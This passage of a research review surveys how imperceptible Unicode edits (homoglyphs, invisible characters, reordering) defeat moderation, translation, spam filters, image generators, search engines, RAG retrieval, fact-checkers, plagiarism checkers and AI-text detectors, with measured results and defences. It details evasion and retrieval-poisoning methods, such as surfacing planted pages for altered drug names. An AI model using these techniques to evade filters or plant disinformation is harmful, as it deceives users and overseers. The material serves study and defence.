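| Google Cloud Natural Language, negativity | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
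| IBM Watson, negativity | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics, negativity | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

For English-to-Italian translation, Pajola and Conti compared each service's translation of the altered tweet with its translation of the unaltered tweet. A score of 1 means the edit did not change the translation.

| Translation service | One character per negative word | One between all letters |
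|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| IBM | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Microsoft | 0.47 | 0.34 |

In one case, Google Translate turned "I wanna kill you" into "ti voglio bene", Italian for "I love you". Pajola and Conti had not aimed for that sentence, and their method lets an attacker degrade a translation but not choose the new wording.

The researchers conclude that 11 of the 12 services were vulnerable and eight were heavily affected. The second figure is more useful, because they counted a service as vulnerable if its scores changed at all. Perspective counted as vulnerable, for example, but its median score for the altered tweets was still 0.83, so a website that removed every comment scoring above 0.8 would have caught at least half of them.

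Pajola and Conti suspected that the resistant services process text letter by letter and discard letters outside their vocabulary. They couldn't look inside the services, so they trained their own models on tweets and tested them on 75,000 negative tweets. The table shows how often each model misclassified a negative tweet as positive.

| Neural network | Plain text | One character per negative word | One between all letters |
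|---|---|---|---|
| Reads letters, discards unknown ones | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Reads letters, marks unknown ones | 7.6% | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Reads words, discards unknown ones | 6.9% | 37.8% | 37.2% |
| Reads words, marks unknown ones | 6.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |

The two networks that read letters differ only in how they treat an unknown character. The attack nearly tripled the error rate of one but didn't affect the other, which discards unknown characters. Discarding doesn't help a network that reads words, because it removes the whole altered word, and in these tweets the altered words were the negative ones. This supports Pajola and Conti's explanation, although it can't prove that Perspective or Amazon's services worked this way.

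#### How the vendors responded

Both groups of researchers informed the companies. More than two years later, in late 2023, Boucher found that the companies had changed almost nothing. The exception was Google Translate, which had become robust against homoglyphs and invisible characters but was still vulnerable to bidirectional controls.

The response to Trojan Source was much stronger, and Boucher suggests several reasons. Retraining a large model takes time and money, the press paid less attention to the attacks on models, and security teams and machine-learning teams can each expect the other to act. The way the researchers reported the problem may also have contributed. They wrote to people they knew at the companies instead of using the official bug bounty programmes, because faults in machine-learning systems did not seem to qualify.

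Companies update these services without announcing every change, so the 2021 figures are evidence only of how the services were built then.

### Spam filters on phones

Before testing any spam filter, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, checked which edits arrive intact on the recipient's phone. For each kind of edit, they sent ten messages from one Samsung phone to another and to an iPhone, as ordinary text messages and over RCS, the newer system that uses the internet.

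| Edit | Arrived intact on both phones? |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Yes |
| Homoglyphs | Yes |
| Reordering | No |

The reordering failed because the sender's messaging app corrupted the override while composing the message. Salman and colleagues therefore exclude reordering from the realistic threats. This may underestimate the threat, because the fault was in one app and bulk senders normally use other software. The edits that do survive can raise the price of sending a text message, because a single Cyrillic letter or zero-width space forces the phone to use a less compact encoding. This reduces the limit from 160 characters to 70, so spammers who pay per message may have to pay for two or three messages instead of one.

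Salman and colleagues then tested three phone apps that filter spam by its content (Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone). They used a new SIM card so that the sender's reputation couldn't affect the results. They also tested seven filters that other researchers had published, and trained several of their own. The table shows the share of spam that a selection of these filters caught:

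| Filter | Plain spam | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| Published filter using DistilBERT | 97.7% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| Published filter using RoBERTa | 99.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| The researchers' own BERT filter | 99.0% | 94.9% | 41.3% |

Both edits roughly halved the share of spam that the apps caught. Salman and colleagues also tried a visible edit, putting an ordinary space inside words typical of spam, and it worked almost as well. The apps caught between 47 and 55 percent of that spam. Spammers who don't mind looking careless therefore gain little from Unicode edits. Imperceptible edits are more useful for imitating a bank or a delivery company, where a badly spelled message would arouse suspicion.

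The tokenizer explanation mostly fits the other three filters. Invisible characters barely affected the BERT and DistilBERT filters but severely weakened the RoBERTa one. However, if the tokenizer removed every invisible character, the BERT filter should have caught as much spam as before, and it caught about four percentage points less. Other published BERT filters lost more. The paper doesn't explain these losses.

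The exact percentages call for some caution. Salman and colleagues describe a test set of 300 spam messages, but no whole number out of 300 gives 94.9 percent, so the test set was probably a different size. This doesn't matter for the large drops.

#### Training on altered messages

A developer can try to make a filter robust through adversarial training, which adds altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. Salman and colleagues retrained their BERT filter on messages altered in nine ways, six visible and three imperceptible. It then caught 99.5 percent of the spam with homoglyphs, up from 41.3 percent. The cost was small: the share of legitimate messages it blocked rose from 0.30 to 0.82 percent. (The paper gives two accounts of where the altered messages came from, the training set and the test set. If they came from the test set, the improvement would look larger than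 it was.)

Attackers can choose an edit that the developer didn't anticipate, so the more informative experiment trained the filter only on inserted letters and invisible characters. It then caught other kinds of misspelling almost as well as the fully trained filter. Against homoglyphs it reached 79.7 percent, much better than before but about 20 percentage points behind the fully trained version. Training on one kind of edit helps with similar ones, but homoglyphs are apparently too different from misspellings and invisible characters to benefit fully.

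Combining several filters also helps if the system blocks every message that at least one of them flags. Under this rule, the seven published filters together caught 83.4 percent of the homoglyph spam. They caught only 24.7 percent when a majority had to flag a message, because most of them shared the same weakness. But the rule also combines the filters' false positives. One of the seven wrongly blocked 13 percent of legitimate messages on its own, so the combination must block at least that many.

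Salman and colleagues notified the developers of the apps and services six months before publication and received no reply. Their study is recent, but BERT and its relatives date from 2018 and 2019, and a large chatbot may judge the same messages quite differently. In Graves's tests, recent chatbots could decode zero-width characters with help. This shows that the characters reach such models, but it doesn't mean the models would mistake spam for an ordinary message.

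### Homoglyphs in image generators

Homoglyphs can add meaning of their own in an image generator, whereas in the attacks described so far they mainly hide words from the model. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced single letters with homoglyphs in the text descriptions given to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion.

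DALL-E 2 produced cities in various styles for the prompt "A city in bright sunshine". When the Greek capital alpha replaced the Latin A, the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two resembled Athens. Replacing the o of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a similar Korean, Indian or Arabic character changed the faces, clothes and jewellery to match stereotypes of the corresponding culture. The altered words, "A" and "of", have almost no meaning, so the effect can't come from the loss of an important word.

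Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to CLIP, a model that both generators use to turn the description into numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Captions with Greek letters presumably tend to accompany pictures of Greece, so the model can learn to associate the letters with the place.

They measured the strength of the association in two ways. The first compares pictures made with and without the foreign letter. If xᵢ is a picture made from the plain description, x̃ᵢ one made with the letter, and zᵢ a description that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town", then

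Relative Bias = (1/N) Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ),

where N is the number of comparisons and S is a score for how well a picture matches a description. A result of 50 percent means that the letter made the pictures match the named culture 50 percent better on average. In Stable Diffusion, the Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while the Korean letter and one used in African languages had a strong effect on people. The Cyrillic letter had a weaker but still noticeable effect.

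These measurements don't quite reproduce the attack, because Struppek and colleagues inserted the foreign letter as a separate word, as in "A small o town", which any reader would notice. The evidence for disguised letters comes from individual examples like the city and the actress.

The second test, without images, measured how similar CLIP's embeddings of a script's letters were to its embeddings of words about the associated culture. The association was statistically significant for all five scripts tested, with effects between 1.07 and 1.86 standard deviations. In a version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages, the effects ranged from −0.46 to 0.40 and none was significant. A model trained on plenty of ordinary Greek text would be less likely to associate a Greek letter with Greece.

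Struppek and colleagues also repaired the original CLIP by training it for 500 steps to produce nearly the same numbers for five look-alikes of the letter o as for the Latin letter itself. This removed almost all the bias and barely changed the quality of the pictures. The repair covers only those five characters, so a developer would have to repeat it for others.

People who type their own descriptions are unlikely to insert such letters by accident. The risk comes from descriptions they copy from a website or get from a tool that promises to improve their wording. Whoever supplies the text could insert the letters to make a harmless request produce racist stereotypes.

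### Is every text model vulnerable?

Boucher writes that any machine-learning model that takes text from users is "theoretically vulnerable", but elsewhere in the thesis limits the claim to models without adequate defences. The difference is important because some program, even if only a tokenizer, always prepares the text before a model receives it.

Call this preparation step g, so that the whole system computes f(g(x)). If the original and altered texts are the same after preparation, so that g(p(x)) = g(x), then

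f(g(p(x))) = f(g(x)),

whatever the model f does. The attack can't succeed, even on a badly trained model. BERT's tokenizer meets this condition for zero-width characters, and so does Pajola and Conti's network that discards unknown letters. The claim is therefore false for particular combinations of edit and system.

A system could meet the same condition for deletions by carrying out the backspaces, and for reorderings by putting the characters in displayed order. Homoglyphs are harder to handle, because a table that turned every Cyrillic а into a Latin one would also damage real Russian text. Reading the text from an image needs no such table but introduces reading errors.

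A model may give the same output even when the prepared texts differ. Salman and colleagues' retrained filter received the homoglyphs and still recognized nearly all the spam. This protection is weaker than a rule because the model learned it from examples, and a new edit may fall outside what it has learned.

Even the weaker claim is a serious warning, because an attacker needs only one kind of edit that gets through. By late 2023 Google Translate could handle homoglyphs and invisible characters, but it could still have output the wrong digits for a payment instruction with a reordered account number.

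## Hiding and planting pages in search engines

A search engine matches two texts, the query and the page, whereas a moderation filter checks one text at a time. An altered spelling in either the query or the page can prevent a match. If both contain the same altered spelling, they produce a match that no ordinary query would.

Boucher and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a dishonest company could hide bad news in its financial filings from the specialist search engines that stock analysts use. An altered query can do as much damage. A search for "The meaning of life" returned nothing when the query contained 250 zero-width joiners, which are invisible characters. Google later handled zero-width joiners much better than most other edits.

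### The copied name

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, combined an altered page with an altered query. In their example, a woman called Eve wants people to believe in an unproven drug:

1. Eve sets up several websites that praise the drug, and alters its name in the same way wherever it appears.
2. She submits the sites to search engines and waits until they are in the index.
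3. She promotes the drug on social media, using the altered name.
4. A reader who wants to check the claim copies the name from the post into a search box.
5. The search engine looks for that exact spelling and finds it only on Eve's sites.

Someone who types the name gets the ordinary results, which are unlikely to include Eve's sites. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that the altered spelling hides the pages from regulators who don't know it.

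Eve can't change the search engine or push her pages above competing ones, so she relies on having no competitors for the altered drug name. The trick is useful only if honest pages about the drug already exist. If the drug's name were newly invented, her sites would come up first anyway.

### Three measures

Let x be the ordinary query, x′ the altered query and S(x) the set of addresses on the first page of results for x. Let u′ be the address of an altered page about the same subject. Boucher and colleagues define three scores:

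- **Disruption** = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|. This is the share of the ordinary results that the altered query fails to return.
- **Hiding** = 0 if u′ is in S(x), and 1 otherwise. A score of 1 means that the ordinary query misses the altered page.
- **Surfacing** = 1 if u′ is in S(x′), and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means that the altered query finds the altered page.

If an ordinary query returns ten results and the altered query returns three of them, disruption is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. For hiding and surfacing, the researchers average the zeros and ones over all the pages tested, and Eve needs high scores on both.

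### A copy of Simple Wikipedia

The researchers couldn't put text directly into Google's or Bing's index, so they built a website and asked both companies to index it. They picked 100 articles at random from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English, and published eight versions of each. One was unaltered. Three had an invisible character between every pair of neighbouring characters, one replaced each character with a random homoglyph, and one stored the text backwards after a right-to-left override. The last two contained extra X's followed by a backspace or a delete character.

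The researchers spent a year trying to get the whole site into Google's index, but Google still left some pages out. Bing indexed fewer pages than Google, even though the researchers launched a second copy of the site and combined the results from both.

For the hiding test, they searched for each article's ordinary title among the pages with one kind of edit. For the surfacing test, they searched the whole site for the altered title. Boucher gives these average scores in the thesis:

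| Version | Google, hiding | Google, surfacing | Bing, hiding | Bing, surfacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Zero-width space | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Zero-width joiner | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Homoglyphs | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Right-to-left override | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| X and backspace | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
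| X and delete | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

On Google, Eve could use overrides and homoglyphs both to hide pages and to plant them. Joiners and non-joiners hid almost no pages, so Google evidently ignored them. This fits the Unicode Consortium's advice to search tools, though Google may also have fixed the problem after the report about "The meaning of life". The zero-width space still hid every page.

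Bing seems to have had no defence against any of the edits. The override surfaced the altered page every time. Non-joiners and zero-width spaces had perfect hiding scores, and surfacing scores of 0.93 and 0.87. The last two rows of the table matter less because most browsers show the extra X's.

### Why the control failed on Google

Google returned the unaltered pages only 39 percent of the time, although they should have been the easiest to find. Boucher suspects that Google treated the unaltered, joiner and non-joiner versions as duplicates and showed one at random.

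The surfacing scores support the idea that Google ignores joiners and non-joiners. If it does, the three versions of a title are the same query and should bring up the same results. The scores add up to 0.39 + 0.45 + 0.34 = 1.18, so a typical results page contained about one of the three copies.

The low control score is therefore a product of the test site, and it makes the other surfacing scores hard to interpret. Boucher's summary subtracts the control score and credits the override with a gain of 59 percentage points. But an unaltered page on the open web doesn't compete with two copies of itself, so neither the control score of 0.39 nor the 59-point gain is a good guide to ordinary searching. The override's score of 0.98 is more useful on its own, because it suggests that Google kept the reversed spelling in its index and matched it.

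Both tests searched only the researchers' own site, where the altered pages had almost no competition. This makes the hiding results more convincing, since the pages still didn't reach the top ten, but it makes the surfacing results less convincing. On the open web, a search engine might treat the altered name as a typing error and show results for the ordinary one. Eve would also need enough pages to fill the first screen, and the experiment checked only whether one page appeared.

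Another difficulty is that the test site had every character altered, whereas Eve might alter only one letter. Random homoglyphs could make the text look odd. For a later test, the researchers chose homoglyphs by hand to reduce the visible differences, but they used that version only on Elasticsearch. The Google and Bing scores for homoglyphs therefore come from text whose changes a reader might have noticed.

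Incomplete indexing is a bigger problem for the attack than for the scores, which leave out the missing pages. A new site with unknown owners may wait months to be indexed. The researchers probably made indexing harder by submitting eight near-identical copies of articles that were already online.

### Elasticsearch

Elasticsearch is open-source search software that organisations run on their own computers. The researchers could load their pages directly, so they used all 224,219 articles in Simple Wikipedia. Every edit hid the altered pages completely, and all but one surfaced them 99 percent of the time. Inserting a zero-width space between every pair of characters never surfaced them.

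Boucher concludes that Elasticsearch ignores zero-width spaces in queries, but another of the results contradicts this. In one version of the experiment, the researchers put a random number of zero-width spaces into the title words. The ordinary query found none of those pages, while the query with zero-width spaces found 99 percent of them. If Elasticsearch had dropped the zero-width spaces from the query, both queries would have found the same pages.

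A likelier reason is that Elasticsearch by default treats a zero-width space as a gap between words. The title "dog", with these spaces between its letters, becomes the three words d, o and g. Every page altered this way is full of single letters, so the right page doesn't stand out. An attacker can therefore do worse with too many edits than with a few.

### A hundred questions on the open web

In a separate test, Boucher and colleagues sent Google and Bing 100 yes-or-no questions without restricting the search to one site. They inserted one, three, five, seven or nine edits at random positions and measured disruption. The table gives the increase in disruption with nine edits:

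| Edit | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% |
| Reordering | 99% | 98% |
| X and delete | 66% | 90% |

Reordering needed the fewest edits, and three were enough to remove about nine tenths of the ordinary results on Google. The other effective techniques disrupted results more as the number of edits rose, because a single edit may fall in an unimportant word.

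This test doesn't use the artificial site, but it shows only that altered queries lose the ordinary results, not that an attacker's page would replace them. The researchers examined the 26,404 results that appeared only for altered queries. The most common sources were Wikipedia, with 1,351, and the research-sharing site ResearchGate, with 1,132.

The pages that came up most often matched the queries by accident. One document appeared 121 times, for 74 different queries, because its text and address both had gaps between the letters. Another had an address that spelled English words backwards, one letter at a time, much like a query stored in reverse. Bing was apparently matching fragments of text. An attacker who used reordering would have to outrank such pages, though a page written for one particular altered name should match that name better than they do.

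### Who copies a search term?

Eve's plan depends on readers copying the name, because typing it, even with a mistake, leaves out the edit. Boucher argues that the attack needs only some readers to copy the name or use a click-to-search function, but doesn't estimate how many do. The experiments involved no human searchers.

The number of people Eve's pages reach depends on this number multiplied by others. Suppose a post reaches 100,000 people, one in twenty looks up the drug, and one in ten of those copies the name. Eve's pages then reach 500 people. The other 4,500 who look up the drug see the ordinary results and may reply to the post with what they found.

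Readers are more likely to copy a name that is long and unfamiliar, as drug names often are. Copying is also convenient on a phone, where a reader can select a word and search for it without typing. Eve could avoid relying on readers to copy the altered name by posting a link that opens a search for it. She could as easily link to her own site, but a search page appears neutral.

### Chatbots and summaries in 2023

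The same researchers tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4, and Google's Bard, two early chatbots that searched the web. They entered each altered form of the article titles in a new conversation and compared the cited sources with those for the ordinary title.

| Edit | Change in Bing's sources | Change in Bard's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left override | 100% | 100% |
| Homoglyphs | 93% | 100% |
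| Invisible characters and deletions | 18–35% | 23–40% |

The wording of the answers changed in a similar pattern. The smaller changes are hard to interpret, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. The experiment also measured only disruption. A chatbot that can't parse a title may cite irrelevant pages or none, which is little help to Eve unless the chatbot cites her pages. Both companies have since replaced these products, so the figures are of historical interest.

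Boucher and colleagues also attacked programs that summarize web pages. Their method, Mikado, starts by altering every character of an article. It then makes 20 copies, removes 250 edits at random from each, and keeps the copy whose summary least resembles the original article's summary. It repeats this until removing more edits would make the two summaries too similar.

They applied it to 500 news articles and three summarizing models, using only one of the models to choose the edits. Similarity on the BLEU scale, here running from 0 to 1, fell to about 0.1 for that model and stayed below 0.2 for the other two. (The paper also reports that a plagiarism checker missed every altered text.)

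These scores exaggerate the harm, because two good summaries of one article can use different words. In an example that scored 0.21, the article was about a man who had secretly filmed a colleague. The summary of the altered text left out the number of videos the police had found, but it still reported the filming and the colleague's complaint, and would not have misled a reader.

### Hiding evidence from a fact-checker

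Automated fact-checking also depends on search. In a typical system, one model finds relevant pages, another picks the sentences closest to the claim, and a third classifies those sentences as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) tried to hide the relevant sentences from such a system. They used FEVER, a collection of claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia.

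They used the search method from the 2021 attacks on language models to alter up to five sentences per claim, with at most five edits per sentence. Percentages in the second and third columns show the share of claims that the system judged correctly.

| Edit | Supported claims | Refuted claims | Altered sentences still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – |
| Homoglyphs | 39.6% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
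| Reordering | 37.8% | 49.5% | 55.1% |
| Deletions | 38.9% | 49.7% | 60.5% |

Most of the changed verdicts became "not enough information" rather than the opposite answer. The last column shows that much of the damage came after retrieval. The system still found more than half of the altered sentences but couldn't use them, presumably because the edits had corrupted the important names and verbs.

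When Abdelnabi and Fritz chose homoglyphs to lower a sentence's retrieval score and allowed more edits, the system retrieved only 16.5 percent of the altered sentences. Its accuracy on supported claims fell to 25.9 percent. Rewording the claims afterwards hardly helped, which makes sense because the homoglyphs were in the evidence.

The attack worked only when the altered sentence replaced the original. When the attacker added altered copies but left the original in place, accuracy on supported claims stayed at 88.3 percent, almost the same as without an attack. Hiding is therefore most useful to someone who controls the only copy of a text, such as the company with the embarrassing filing. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but professional fact-checkers normally consult several sources, and a person who opens the altered page can still read the sentence.

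### Search by meaning

Many newer search systems turn the query and each passage into embeddings and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so they don't depend on exact words. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from those passages. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of planted passages, names Google Search with AI Overview as one product that uses embedding-based retrieval.

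Such a system might place an altered word near the ordinary one, or the odd tokens might move it far from it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing surfacing in *EmoRAG*. They planted five texts containing an emoticon (a face made of punctuation marks) in databases with millions of entries, then added the same emoticon to unrelated queries.

When the query contained the emoticon, all six general retrieval models tested returned the planted texts almost every time. Queries without it never returned those texts, and a different emoticon didn't work either. Eve can therefore hide a text from ordinary queries and surface it for chosen ones, even though these systems are supposed to match meaning. The largest models were the most vulnerable. A single emoticon was very effective at the start of the query but not at the end.

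An emoticon in a drug's name is visible, and an ordinary reader would find it odd. Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to rare tokens, which seldom appear in the training data and which the models represent badly. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word also produces rare tokens, so it could have a similar effect. An invisible character might have no effect if the tokenizer deletes it, and Zhou's experiments don't settle either case.

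*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested typing errors and paraphrases instead of Unicode edits. Paraphrasing had a small effect, about 3 percent, on a set of questions averaging 17.6 words. The study suggests that length is part of the reason, because changing one token matters more in a short query. This puts someone who pastes in a drug's name at greater risk, since the altered word may be the whole query.

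Look-alike characters appear in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems that read social web pages. It mainly tests whether a model obeys instructions planted in those pages. The paper recommends normalizing text to counter zero-width characters and homoglyphs, but for most homoglyphs this works only with an added table of look-alikes.

None of these studies repeats the Google and Bing experiment on a current AI search product. The outcome is hard to predict because these products often write their own search queries from the user's question. A model that recognizes the altered name may search for the ordinary one, which would defeat the attack without anyone noticing. If the model copies the altered name unchanged, the user gets Eve's claims as a finished answer and may never look at the list of sites.

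### Signs of use

No documented campaign has used this method, but the open-web test wasn't designed to find one. Boucher and colleagues didn't check whether the pages returned for altered queries belonged to malicious campaigns, and their random edits would have matched an attacker's chosen spelling only by luck.

Outsiders can't easily look for such pages, because they would need to know how each page's author altered the name. Search companies could look more easily by counting the queries that contain an override or a word that mixes scripts, and checking whether many people had pasted the same odd spelling, much as GitHub searched its own records for Trojan Source. The researchers told the operators of the two commercial search engines about the problem before publishing, but neither their paper nor Boucher's thesis reports a fix or a search of the logs.

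## Evading plagiarism and AI-text detectors

A plagiarism checker is a search engine that looks for passages of an essay in a large collection of existing texts, so a Unicode edit that hides a web page from Google can also hide a copied paragraph from the checker. The same edit disrupts programs that detect machine-written text or identify a text's author, though for different reasons.

### Three tasks and one altered sentence

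In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, a study of ways to conceal a writer's style, Dilworth (2026) experimented on the sentence "Privacy for the weak, transparency for the powerful." A writer could replace the "e" in the first "the" and the "o" in the second "for" with Cyrillic look-alikes.

A plagiarism checker compares short sequences of words with those in its sources. For example, a sentence with eight words and 43 letters contains six overlapping three-word sequences. The third word is in the first three sequences and the sixth word is in the last three, so changing one letter in each of these two words alters all six. Many checkers store each sequence as a fingerprint, a number computed from its characters, and changing one character normally changes the number.

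Some AI-text detectors use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, because machines tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Suppose the model gives each of the eight words a probability of 1/4, which is 2⁻². The average exponent is −2. If the two altered words drop to about one in a million (2⁻²⁰), the average becomes

(6 × −2 + 2 × −20) / 8 = −6.5,

and the sentence looks much less like a machine's work. Other detectors are classifiers that developers have trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. They receive the altered words as tokens that were rare or absent in those examples.

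Authorship programs measure stylistic habits. Burrows's Delta, a standard method, compares how often two texts use the most common words. In the altered sentence, the counts of "the" and "for" each fall from two to one, and two words appear that the author has never used elsewhere.

### Plagiarism checkers

Around 2010, commercial plagiarism checkers had almost no defence against homoglyphs. *Plagiarism Detection in Texts Obfuscated with Homoglyphs* (Alvi, Stevenson and Clough, 2017) describes the early tests. Gillam and colleagues tried seven systems in 2010, and six found no similarity between a text and its homoglyph copy. In a 2013 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, 13 of 15 systems failed in the same way. Kakkonen and Mozgovoy reported in 2010 that none of the systems they tested detected any plagiarism, but they also used other tricks, such as scanned images of text and background-coloured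 letters in the spaces between words.

Students could also tamper with the file instead of the characters. *Plagiarism software can be beaten by simple tech tricks* (Fearn, 2011) reported on work by James Heather of the University of Surrey, who pointed out that plagiarism software checks only the text it extracts from a document. Changing a PDF's character map, which links the shapes on the page to characters, makes the software extract text that differs from what the page shows, as a malicious font does.

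Alvi and colleagues tested two remedies on 5,185 pairs of documents, using a collection in which another team had already put homoglyphs into the suspicious texts. One remedy replaces every look-alike using Unicode's table of confusables and then compares three-word sequences. The other leaves the letters alone and accepts words that nearly match. For two words of equal length,

similarity = 1 − (number of differing letters) / (length of the word),

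so "play" with one homoglyph scores 0.75 against the original. The table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards a program for finding copied passages, avoiding false matches and not splitting one passage into several.

| How the copied text was disguised, besides homoglyphs | Confusables table | Near-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.717 | 0.662 |
| Random changes | 0.707 | 0.688 |
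| Translation | 0.632 | 0.626 |
| Summary | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| Whole collection | 0.670 | 0.644 |

Most earlier systems had scored 0 on this collection, so both remedies were a large improvement. Scores on summaries were low because summaries share few word sequences with their sources, not because of homoglyphs.

Near-matching worked best when the program accepted words with a similarity of only 0.45. At that level "cat" matches "car", and false alarms are limited only because the program requires three matches in a row. An attacker can easily counter the method by adding a single zero-width space to a word, because this changes the word's length and the program gives words of unequal length a similarity of 0. The confusables table wrongly rewrote genuine foreign characters, including a currency symbol that it turned into a c.

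These remedies did not reach every product. In the 2023 study of search engines, Boucher and colleagues also pasted 50 altered quotations into the plagiarism checker of Grammarly, a popular writing tool. It missed all 50, whether they were altered with homoglyphs, reordering or any of the kinds of invisible character. They couldn't test deletions because the browser applied the deletion controls before Grammarly received the text. They made as many edits as each quotation allowed, so the result doesn't show how few edits would have been enough to evade detection.

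Many universities use Turnitin's plagiarism checker. According to Turnitin's *Integrity Flags in the new, enhanced Similarity Report*, the software now replaces look-alikes with the ordinary characters before it searches for matches, and it also flags them for the marker if the document has at least 500 characters, not counting spaces. A separate flag covers hidden text, such as white letters on a white page. One such trick is to put invisible quotation marks around a copied passage, which removes it from the report if the marker chooses to exclude quotations.

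Turnitin gives no figures for how often the swap succeeds. The University of Queensland tells its staff that the software will "usually" restore spaces that a student has replaced with another character. If it doesn't, staff can replace the characters themselves and submit the essay again.

### AI-text detectors

Max Wolff and Stuart Wolff described one of the first attacks of this kind in *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (2020). A detector based on RoBERTa caught 97.44 percent of 5,000 texts written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After they replaced every a and e with its Cyrillic look-alike, it caught 0.26 percent. When they changed only 1.5 percent of the characters, it caught 13.57 percent. Replacing vowels reduced detection more than replacing the same number of consonants.

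To see why, the researchers had a small version of GPT-2 predict each word and recorded how far down its list of guesses the actual word came. The average position was 14 for machine text, 128 for human text and 371 for altered machine text. The altered text didn't resemble human writing, which is normally much more predictable. The detector had learned to recognize patterns typical of GPT-2's text and labelled everything else human.

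In October 2026, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, repeated the attack on another RoBERTa detector:

| Characters replaced | Average number per text | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 15% | 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
| 30% | 89 | 59% |

The effect levels off at a substitution rate of 20 percent, although further substitutions still damage words that were intact. If the program picks letters at random, about 67 percent of five-letter words contain a substitute at a rate of 20 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and 83 percent at a rate of 30 percent. The detector apparently classified the remaining texts as machine-written whether or not it recognized the words.

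This detector was strongly biased towards labelling text as machine-generated. At its normal threshold, it also gave that label to 76.3 percent of human-written scientific abstracts. This bias probably explains why homoglyphs did less damage than in 2020. It makes the detector harder to evade, but it also causes the detector to wrongly flag honest writers.

In broader tests, the attack's success depended heavily on how well the detector was prepared. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark by Dugan and colleagues, includes an attack that replaces every character it can with a look-alike that an untrained eye would miss. According to Dilworth, this attack lowered the performance of GPTZero, a commercial detector, by only 0.3 percent, but lowered the performance of the other detectors by an average of 40.6 percent.

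A contest based on the benchmark followed in January 2025. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that homoglyphs were the hardest attack to defend against, with a detection rate of 49.2 percent, even though the entrants had the code that produced them. The organizers found it difficult to train a robust model without cleaning the text first. Yet the two winning teams, Leidos and Pangram, detected 97.7 percent of the machine texts across all the attacks.

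A few edits may be enough to evade a detector that is not prepared for them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, found that two to six typing errors or homoglyphs in a text of about 120 tokens made most detectors perform worse than guessing. The edits made the machine texts less predictable than the human ones, so the detectors ranked the human texts as more likely to be machine-written. Two trained classifiers resisted the edits. So did a watermark, a statistical pattern built into the generating model's choice of tokens, because a few edits disturb only a few tokens.

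*SilverSpeak* (2025), by Aldan Creo and Shushanta Pudasaini, altered more of each text and also defeated watermarks. Across seven detectors, the average correlation between the verdicts and the truth fell from 0.64 to −0.01. The detectors had begun to give every text the same label, which was "human" for some detectors and "AI-generated" for others.

#### When the human text has the same edits

Most of these experiments altered only machine-generated text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, made the same edits to human text and tested nine detectors on both. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of unaltered human documents. The table shows six of the nine. The first four measure how predictable the text is, and the last two are trained classifiers.

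| Detector | AI text caught, plain | AI text caught, homoglyphs | AI text caught, zero-width | Human text flagged, homoglyphs | Human text flagged, zero-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 16% | 80% | 0% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 8% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2 | 38% | 61% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 11% | 95% | 0% | 98% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
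| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A student who adds zero-width characters to a chatbot's essay could therefore evade one detector but make another almost certain to flag it. The log-likelihood detector caught much more machine text under this attack, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including human text. A larger language model improved Fast-DetectGPT's performance on unaltered text but didn't help against the attack, and the detector flagged 99.9 percent of human documents containing zero-width characters.

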